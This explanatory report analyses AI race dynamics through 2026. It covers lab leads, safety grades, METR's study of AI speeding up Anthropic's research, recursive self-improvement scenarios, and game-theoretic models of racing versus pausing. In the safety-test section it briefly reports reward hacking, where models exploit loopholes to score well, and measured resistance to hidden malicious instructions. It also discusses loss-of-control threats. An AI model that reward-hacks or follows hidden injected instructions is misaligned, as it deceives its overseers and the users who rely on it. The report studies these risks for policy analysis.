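In 2022 Anthropic finished training the first Claude, and Amodei decided to keep testing it internally, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic lost its lead because the safety delay was longer than the lead. Publication wasn't the cause, since Anthropic had kept Claude to itself. By March 2024 it had released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public. Alexander's first step, that whoever finishes first settles the outcome, did not apply to chatbots of that strength. A careful builder can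 fall behind and recover if progress is gradual, but not in a hard takeoff.

The second attempt went better, at least by Amodei's account. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Amodei says many companies secured their systems in the meantime, and thinks the delay used up a significant part of a lead of several months. The strategy calls for using a lead this way. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei lists as sacrifices hurt Anthropic, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them.

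Calvin complained that Anthropic had commented, after a White House accord on AI, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, and according to Mowshowitz he also accepts that a company can race to the top from second place. Such a company has no lead to give up, but it can still do safety research and set an example.

### Whether the best people join the careful side

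Alexander hoped that the smartest researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good. OpenAI's first weeks partly support that hope. On launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone in the new organisation. OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 a year each. The day after the launch, it raised that by $100,000 and added some shares in Y Combinator, the startup investor. Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one member of the team about $1.25 million a year. Altman reported people saying that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

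So some very good researchers turned down a lot of money for a cause. But Hassabis ran the company they turned down, and three weeks later he sent Alexander's essay to Musk as a warning. Leaders at both laboratories worried about safety and could see their own side as the careful one. Alexander's unfair race depends on the talent gathering in one place, but researchers who disagree about which company is Dr. Good will spread across several.

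Anthropic's founding team in 2021 included people who had discovered scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more computation and data, and who had led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3. A careful builder could hardly find more useful recruits, yet OpenAI launched ChatGPT the year after they left. In the version of the race where the builders' characters are fixed, Dr. Good becomes the favourite only if her team's talent is worth more than everything she gives up by being careful. Losing these people didn't slow OpenAI nearly enough to meet that condition.

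In his second essay on slowing the industry down, Amodei describes a subtler way for talent to help. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would let careful companies influence careless ones through the job market. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite a safety practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. Amodei is also describing his own company's success, and his account covers only candidates who accepted its offers.

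Researchers' motives are harder to judge now than they were in 2015. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) traces Anthropic from a $124 million funding round in May 2021 to a valuation of $965 billion five years later. A researcher who took a fraction of the going rate to join an untested nonprofit was probably sincere about its mission. Someone who joins a company worth nearly a trillion dollars may be just as sincere, but would have good reason to join even if they weren't. So even if many researchers joined the better-graded companies, that would be weak evidence that caution attracts talent, because money and good models attract it too.

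### Whether the better-graded companies trail

If caution were a serious handicap, the most careful companies should be behind. The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is a reasonable place to start checking this. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June and a scale from 0 to 4, like American university grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 race model in which luck plays a part.

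eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the top three as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. In letters, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported, that is a C+ and two Cs. Meta came fourth. Musk's company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

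The two companies at the top of that list don't trail in capability. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Astra was three points behind on a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

Anthropic's grade doesn't seem to have put off customers either. In mid-2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year and Anthropic's at over $4 billion, according to Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said that December that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, against $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to the Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about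 its soaring revenues* (2026). In the third quarter it took in another $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is a rate of about $67 billion a year, though he thinks the company struggled in that quarter relative to OpenAI and others.

The index relies heavily on what companies publish and what they tell the institute, so tests of the models themselves are a useful comparison. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from tests by the safety startup Gray Swan. One test looked for reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another test measured resistance to malicious instructions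 hidden in a document or web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on it, with Anthropic's models close behind. The top two companies in the index also did best on reward hacking, but no one could have predicted either of Google's results from its third place in the index.

### Why a good grade does not make a Dr. Good

These results count against the crudest version of the argument, that any spending on safety dooms a company. They don't refute the model, because none of these companies fits Alexander's definition of Dr. Good, who tests for as long as safety requires. The best overall grade in the industry is a C+, and no company did better than a C− on existential safety, which is what she cares about.

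The scoring rule from the 2013 model, capability minus safety, shows how a more careful company can lead while caution still costs it. Take two companies with made-up values:

- The first has a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.3, so it scores 1.1.
- The second has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.1, so it scores 0.8.

The first company is more careful and it wins, because it is better at building AI. If it raised its safety to 1, its score would fall to 0.4 and it would lose.

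In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team takes the most precautions and still has the highest score, even in races that end in disaster half the time. Someone who saw only the ranking would conclude that caution helps a team win.

The pattern also has more ordinary explanations. Companies with strong models have more revenue, and can spend some of it on safety staff, outside testing and long reports. The sample is also a problem, because the institute grades leading companies, and a builder who waited as long as safety required might have dropped out of that group years ago.

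Anthropic's stated obligations differ from Dr. Good's. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others it affects. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. That may be a sensible policy for a company in its position, but it is the policy of a builder Alexander's definitions left out, one who understands the danger and hurries because of the competition.

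Anthropic argued in a 2026 policy, quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, that if a careful developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It uses this as a reason not to stop, though Alexander used a similar idea, in his line about the most careless person in the world, as a reason not to publish.

### One more racer

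The main objection to the strategy is that every careful builder who enters the race adds a competitor. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, Anthropic pushes others to do both. He considers this a poor deal because he thinks Anthropic's idea of "the top" is still woefully inadequate.

OpenAI is the best test case, since its founders set it up as a counterweight to Google. Seven years later it launched ChatGPT, and the investment that followed reshaped the industry. In a 2023 interview Amodei said that Anthropic hadn't caused this acceleration, and that Google's reaction might be ten times more important than anything else. OpenAI had therefore sped up the company it was meant to restrain. Its former leaders have also started competitors. Anthropic is one, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 even though he testified that he had "extreme concerns" about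 AI. AP reported that the judge in his lawsuit noted that, despite the risks, he was creating a company "in the exact same space". On the institute's grades, these companies now include the two best in the industry and one of those that failed.

Defenders reply that all of this would have happened anyway. Google already had the money, the computers and the researchers, and somebody would eventually have released a popular chatbot. They can add that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years.

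The history of Claude gives this reply some support. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, had built a system similar to ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't have sped up the arrival of such products by much. But the people who built Claude had learned much of their trade at OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would not exist in its present form, and nobody knows how quickly Google would have moved without competition from either company.

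The race models help show what the disagreement depends on. The table gives the chance of a safe AI when μ is 2. In the middle column, all the builders fear disaster, adjust their own safety and have full enmity. Nobody knows anyone's capability. The last column extends the earlier calculation for fixed characters, where one builder is a Dr. Amoral and the rest are Dr. Goods.

| Builders in the race | Everyone adjusts | One careless, the rest careful |
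|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% |
| 4 | 50% | 27% |

Another entrant makes things worse in the middle column, because every builder responds by cutting more corners. It helps in the last column, because it gives the careful side one more chance to be far enough ahead to take precautions without losing the lead. A founder who sees her rivals as Dr. Amorals will therefore expect to do good by joining, but she will do harm if they are people like her, who would have been careful in a smaller race.

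Google's response to ChatGPT suggests that real companies adjust to each other, which supports the objection. The table also leaves out time. If a new careful company provokes its rival into finishing three months sooner, the careful company must also finish three months sooner to keep the same lead.

OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommended merging teams, which reduces the number of racers and lets the combined team spend its whole lead on testing. But this only works if a company agrees that its rival is both ahead and careful enough to deserve the help. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't trust it on safety, and in November 2026 the two companies were still competing, with their best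 models level on Epoch's index.

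## The case for many builders and open release

Merging the leading teams, or backing one careful company, would put the strongest AI in fewer hands. In 2015, Altman and Musk wanted to spread AI more widely, and hoped that sharing research freely would keep any one builder from getting far ahead. If that works, it matters much less whether Dr. Good or Dr. Amoral is in the lead.

### How many AIs could restrain a bad one

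Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have powers that others lacked. Altman expected that many AIs would restrain a bad one, just as humanity copes with the occasional Dr. Evil because most people are decent and can act together. He thought this outcome far more likely than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

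Suppose a careless company's AI starts breaking into other companies' computers. If no other AI is as strong, human security staff have to stop it more or less alone. If hundreds of equally capable systems exist, some of them will already be fixing the weaknesses it would exploit, and others can help trace it and shut it down.

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta released the weights of its Llama models, gave a different version in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can check bad actors because they own more computers to run the models on. This is more realistic than Altman's version, because hardware is so unevenly distributed. But it offers no protection if Dr. Amoral is one of the biggest owners of hardware.

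Altman also assumed that AIs would be about as decent as the people using them, but Alexander disputed this. If nobody knows how to control a very capable AI, then a hundred of them would all be uncontrolled. A defender of many builders can reply that it is enough for most AIs to behave well most of the time, provided they don't all fail together.

Open release might make AI systems fail together, because thousands of products that run on the same released model share its flaws. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms are more likely to race to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike. The many-AIs argument depends on having many independently built systems, and giving everyone the same popular model doesn't provide them.

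Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, defended a related position that doesn't rely on AIs policing each other. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and expected its effects to spread over decades, because organisations take a long time to build products around a new method and reorganise their work. They wanted governments to aim for resilience, meaning the ability to absorb failures and recover. They opposed "nonproliferation" policies that keep capable models in a few hands, because they thought such policies were hard to enforce and likely to leave society dependent on a few companies. They pointed out that many defences don't require control of the model. For example, an email provider can filter out fraudulent messages whichever AI wrote them.

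All these defences take time. In the hard takeoff that Alexander feared, the first AI to pass human level would be far beyond the others within weeks, and rival AIs a few months behind would be almost useless against it. In a gradual takeoff, a careless system does its first damage while people and other AIs can still stop it, and everyone learns from the failure. Choi and colleagues found that firms may even hold back instead of racing, so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments.

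The failures of 2026 partly tested this idea. After AI agents caused several high-profile hacking incidents, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Careless systems had failed visibly, but people didn't agree on what to do, which fits Tan's doubt that a limited accident would slow a race on its own.

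### Secrecy and the concentration of power

Advocates of openness also have a political objection to secrecy. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a proposal to replace single large models with many specialised ones, warns that putting so much power in a few companies contradicts democratic principles. It adds that these companies, whatever their stated commitment to safety, have reasons to under-test their models and under-report the risks so they can release sooner. The objection also applies to Alexander's Dr. Good, because if she keeps her work secret, outsiders have to take her word that she is careful.

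Anthropic faced this problem in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

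In doing that, Anthropic, which claims to be careful, followed Alexander's advice. McCandlish accepted that the secrecy makes METR's work harder to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Letting outside evaluators see the secrets is a reasonable compromise and better than no inspection. But Anthropic still decided what everyone else could read, including evidence about whether its own research was becoming dangerous.

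In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) thought the market for the most capable models would tend towards monopoly. Training such a model is very expensive and running it is cheap, so a company with more customers has lower costs per customer. They thought a dominant company would be under less pressure to rush and have more reason to worry about accidents, but could also charge too much and gain influence over its regulators.

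No AI company has a monopoly so far. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a pure monopoly. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the index was about 1,150, equivalent to roughly nine suppliers of equal size. The largest actual supplier had a 19% share. These figures cover one platform at one time, but a count of the frontier models produced in 2025 suggests even less concentration. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in that count and American ones released 68, so no single country had a monopoly either.

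Power is more concentrated further up the supply chain. In the same study, the three largest cloud companies hold 63% of their market. In 2016, Sutskever said the danger depended on access to an overwhelming amount of hardware, and the benefit depends on it too. Free weights let a university or a small country run a strong model, but they don't provide the computers to train the next one or to run millions of copies. Open release spreads some power, though much less than the founders of OpenAI seem to have hoped.

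### Why more builders may mean less safety

In the 2013 race model, adding teams made every team less careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Their conclusion counts directly against the founders' plan.

Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources in the model, they spend more on speed overall and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

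A simple example, which isn't theirs, shows why a crowded race encourages speed. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed. If a firm with one equal rival doubles its spending, its chance rises from 50% to 67%, an increase of one third. If a firm with nine equal rivals does the same, its chance rises from 10% to 18%, an increase of more than four fifths. Relative to its starting chance, the firm in the crowded race gains much more, so it is willing to give up more safety for that gain.

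Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the number of firms is below a critical level. Beyond that, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's two states rush to deploy for much the same reason.

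Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, they may put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk. Past the critical number, extra resources raise it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, whereas Musk had wanted to empower as many people as possible.

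In this model, a new entrant can improve the outcome if it is a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed, partly because such a project encourages private firms to be more cautious. So the builders' character matters as well as their number, as it did in the earlier race between one Dr. Amoral and several Dr. Goods.

Gan tests the effect of adding laboratories differently, letting each new one bring its own computers instead of taking a share of a fixed supply. The chance of catastrophe still rises, from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a pessimistic scenario, so only the direction is informative. Complete and immediate publication calms the race in the same model, which helps separate two effects of open release. Open release can bring in more builders, which makes the race more dangerous, but it can also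 stop any of them from getting ahead, which makes the race less dangerous if they all fear a catastrophe.

Neither model includes the benefit that Altman expected from having many AIs. In both, a catastrophe at one firm harms every firm, and no rival's AI can contain it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also assume that being first is enormously valuable. Someone who thinks a lead in AI is worth little, and that others can clean up after a careless builder, can accept the mathematics but deny that it describes the industry. Settling that disagreement requires evidence of what leads have been worth.

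### What a lead has been worth so far

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured how long each model stayed at the top of its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, 17 models led the index up to June 2026. They held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

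GPT-4's record is the best evidence here for the many-builders view. OpenAI had the strongest public model for almost a year and couldn't make that lead permanent. A seven-week lead probably wouldn't become permanent either, at least at the level of capability these models had.

The figure of 17 includes cases where a company overtook its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one laboratory to another, over a period that runs later than June. Epoch also treats any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 points to 161.00, though each score had an uncertainty range of more than ten points.

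Time at the top also differs from the lead in Alexander's argument, which is how long a rival would need to catch up unaided. Scores give a rough estimate of that lead, because Epoch AI found that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 155.07, and Meta's Muse Spark, at 154.57, were a little over six points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or between five and six months at that pace. So by mid-2026 two companies were level at the front and at least two more were within about half a year. Free models were also behind, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

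That is close to the world Altman described, with several AIs of similar strength. The steady rise of 14 points a year, or just over one point a month, also looks nothing like a jump from cow to superhuman in a month. But Epoch's comparisons rank models by their public release dates, and the companies' strongest models are often not public. Anthropic's Mythos-class models, for example, were not public for several months.

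### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A hard takeoff would probably begin inside an AI company. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, progress could keep accelerating long before the public saw the results. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow change are weaker here, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

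METR had access to scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but considered that figure very uncertain.

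METR's overall range is wide, at 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

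In informal polls, employees gave a far higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

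People remain in charge of the work. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

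These findings surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace, though he concedes that someone could argue this from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models raises the estimate on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index from about 1.7 to 1.9.

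That differs modestly from Epoch's straight line, since doubling the pace is far short of a jump that leaves nobody time to react. The lower estimate with other companies included is harder to interpret. It may mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, which would eventually widen the gap between them. But OpenAI's best public model was still level with Anthropic's in November.

### How far ahead the evidence reaches

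METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. A speed-up measured over one year is also consistent with several different futures. Suppose, for simplicity, that research ran at its old speed in October 2025 and at twice that speed in October 2026. The table extends this by one year, using this report's own arithmetic.

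| What happens next | Speed in October 2027 |
|---|---|
| The speed-up was a single jump | 2 times the old pace |
| Speed rises by the same amount each year | 3 times |
| Speed doubles each year | 4 times |
| Speed doubles with each equal gain in capability | No limit |

The last row is the self-sustaining case. The first doubling took twelve months. Each later doubling happens at twice the speed of the one before, so the next takes six months and the one after that takes three. These later doublings add up to another twelve months, by the end of which the speed would in theory be infinite. Something would run short before then, but it is unclear whether that would happen after six months or after most of the year.

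METR's data can't distinguish these cases. If the pace had climbed smoothly to double over the year, it would have averaged about 1.5 times the old pace. That is at the very bottom of the 95% interval around the estimate of 1.9, so a single jump fits slightly better. But METR thought AI's contribution had grown during the year, which is some evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz's "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

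When AI progress speeds up, the same lead in time gives a company a larger advantage. At 14 points a year, a company five months behind is about 6 points behind, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. At double that pace, it would be about 12 points behind, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The weaker company could therefore become steadily less able to restrain the stronger one even if it stayed five months behind.

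Gan's takeoff scenario starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the improvement and only about three on the second. By Gan's formula, when the leader finished, a rival five months behind would have made about a third of the improvement, and a rival seven weeks behind about two thirds. The 18 months comes from a scenario, and forecasts for this period vary widely. Gan cites medians of 9 to 18 months, with a one-in-ten chance that it takes longer than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast.

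As of November 2026, the evidence favours a gradual takeoff that has started to speed up. For systems like today's, and for perhaps another year, it supports the case for many builders, because rivals are close together and even a year's lead hasn't been decisive. After that, a builder who publishes because rivals can keep each other in check is relying on somebody to notice if AI progress starts to accelerate itself, and Anthropic has already withheld much of the evidence that would help outsiders notice.

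## The case for slowing every builder

Backing a careful leader and releasing AI to everyone both continue the race. Some critics think nobody should be racing yet, for two reasons. One is that no builder knows how to make superintelligence safe, so it makes little difference whether Dr. Good or Dr. Amoral builds it first. The other is that builders race partly because each expects the rest to, and they might slow down together if each expected the others not to race.

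### If nobody can be Dr. Good

Alexander drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky's work for his account of the control problem, but Yudkowsky doesn't think a careful builder would gain anything by finishing first. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue against good people hurrying to take the lead. They say that learning to make AIs do what their operators intend would normally take much trial and error, and that superintelligence leaves no room for error. The operators of the Chernobyl reactor neglected their safety manuals, but they at least had careful manuals and a well-understood machine. AI engineers have no such manual. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," so a builder's good intentions can't make up for that lack.

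This objection applies to the first step of Alexander's argument, where he assumed that the world gets an AI that protects human values if Dr. Good finishes first. Yudkowsky and Soares think her safety work would delay her by more than any lead she could have. By definition she tests for as long as safety requires, so she would still be testing when someone else finished. Any builder who finished first would have stopped testing too early, and so wouldn't be Dr. Good.

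Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, applies the same reasoning to countries. He calls a race between the United States and China to build AGI a suicide race, because if neither can control what it builds, the machines win. He argues that even someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than extinction has no good reason to build an AI that nobody can control. Both countries could instead build powerful tools after showing that they can control them. The "AGI dictatorship" that OpenAI's founders feared would also need a dictator who could control the AGI, so people who think such control is impossible have less reason to race to prevent it.

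Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence because no technical solution for keeping humans in control is in sight.

Yudkowsky and Soares give today's researchers "almost no chance of success", but that confidence is hard to justify from current models. In the Gray Swan tests, reward hacking rates ranged from under 1% to over 60% across models, which suggests that what a builder does still makes a large difference. However, those tests covered systems that people can still check, and Alexander thought good behaviour in a weak system was poor evidence about a strong one.

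Someone less pessimistic than they are could still favor slowing down. Suppose a careful builder has a 30% chance of making superintelligence safe and a careless one has 5%. It then matters a good deal who wins, but even if the careful builder does, the chance of disaster is 70%. Someone who accepts those figures would want both builders to wait if waiting improved the odds.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

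Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objects to comparing AI with an arms race. In an arms race one side can pull ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI. Grace, in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, lists several things that determine whether hurrying makes sense:

- how much safety slower progress buys
- how far one builder's safety work protects everyone
- how badly off the loser would be
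- how much danger each extra racer adds
- how the others react

Depending on the answers, even a selfish builder may do best by going slowly. Tan got a bleak result by assuming unfavourable answers to some of these questions, namely that the loser gets almost nothing and that the rival is certain to go ahead.

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way. That rhetoric makes each side feel less secure and less willing to talk to the other, which makes a real race more likely.

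Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI and President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears.

The American belief in a Chinese rival does have some evidence behind it. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), opponents of a pause point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who in late 2025 announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. That is a company's plan, though, not a national programme. How much harm the belief in a rival does depends on whether either side would hold back if it trusted the other.

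### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

People who think a race is inevitable usually have in mind a **prisoner's dilemma**, where each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced. In an **assurance game**, each player prefers restraint if the other holds back, and races only if the other does. The same two players can move from one game to the other when their beliefs about disaster change.

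Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence later, but it takes every precaution first, so its AI is always safe. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, its AI causes a disaster 15% of the time. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − W if the rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage
- −C for a disaster, whoever causes it

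In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) between two equally capable states, a racer beats a pauser 82% of the time at the lowest level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot. The expected payoff of racing against a pauser is therefore 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If the racer loses, it gets nothing, but it doesn't suffer a disaster, because the winner was careful. The table applies their formula to all four combinations of racing and pausing.

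| This state | Its rival | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

When C = 1, a disaster is as bad as winning is good. Each state then does better by racing, whether the other pauses (0.57 versus 0.50) or races (0.28 versus 0.06). In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

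When C = 3, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.50 by pausing too and only 0.33 by racing, so neither state has a reason to break a mutual pause. If the rival races, racing is still slightly less bad than pausing. The game has become an assurance game only because both states now think disaster is worse.

The switch comes when C is about 1.6. Above about 8.9, pausing is best even against a rival who races. Anyone who thinks disaster means extinction should set C well above 1.6, and perhaps above 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race is also stable, so two states that would both rather pause will race if each is convinced that the other is racing. Talk of a race can do the most damage in this range.

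A change in the expected *chance* of disaster can have the same effect. If d is the chance that a racing winner causes a disaster, and the speed advantage of racing stays fixed, pausing is the best reply to a pauser when d × (1 + C) is more than about 0.39. At C = 1, raising d from 15% to 20% is enough. So evidence that AI is harder to control than people thought could turn the dilemma into an assurance game, even if nobody changed their view of how bad a disaster would be.

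A smaller prize for winning also helps. If the loser keeps 30% of the value, the switch comes at a C of about 0.8, and a mutual pause is stable in the C = 1 column. This supports Tan's proposal to share the prize. Pausing prevents some disasters even when the rival is sure to race, because a state that pauses still finishes first 18% of the time, and its AI is then safe. In Tan's model, pausing against such a rival prevents none.

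The problem is harder when states are unequal. In one case, a state leads by 0.2 on the capability scale, and racing raises a state's capability by 0.15. At C = 2.5, the leader does best to pause even if its rival races, but the rival does best to race, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It closely resembles Alexander's race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, except that the rival fears disaster as much as the leader does and is reckless only because it is behind.

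Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model assumes that a pause makes AI completely safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think it wouldn't. If they are right, the payoff of 0.50 for a mutual pause would have to come from the value of a world without superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the national AI safety institutes set up since 2023. In an October 2026 poll quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But people may think so because of jobs or electricity bills, and only the decision-maker's belief matters in the model. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that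 Trump has consistently dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

### When firms can respond to each other

In Roussel and colleagues' model each state decides once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, can keep responding to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. Once one does, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk doesn't fall until safety knowledge starts to catch up.

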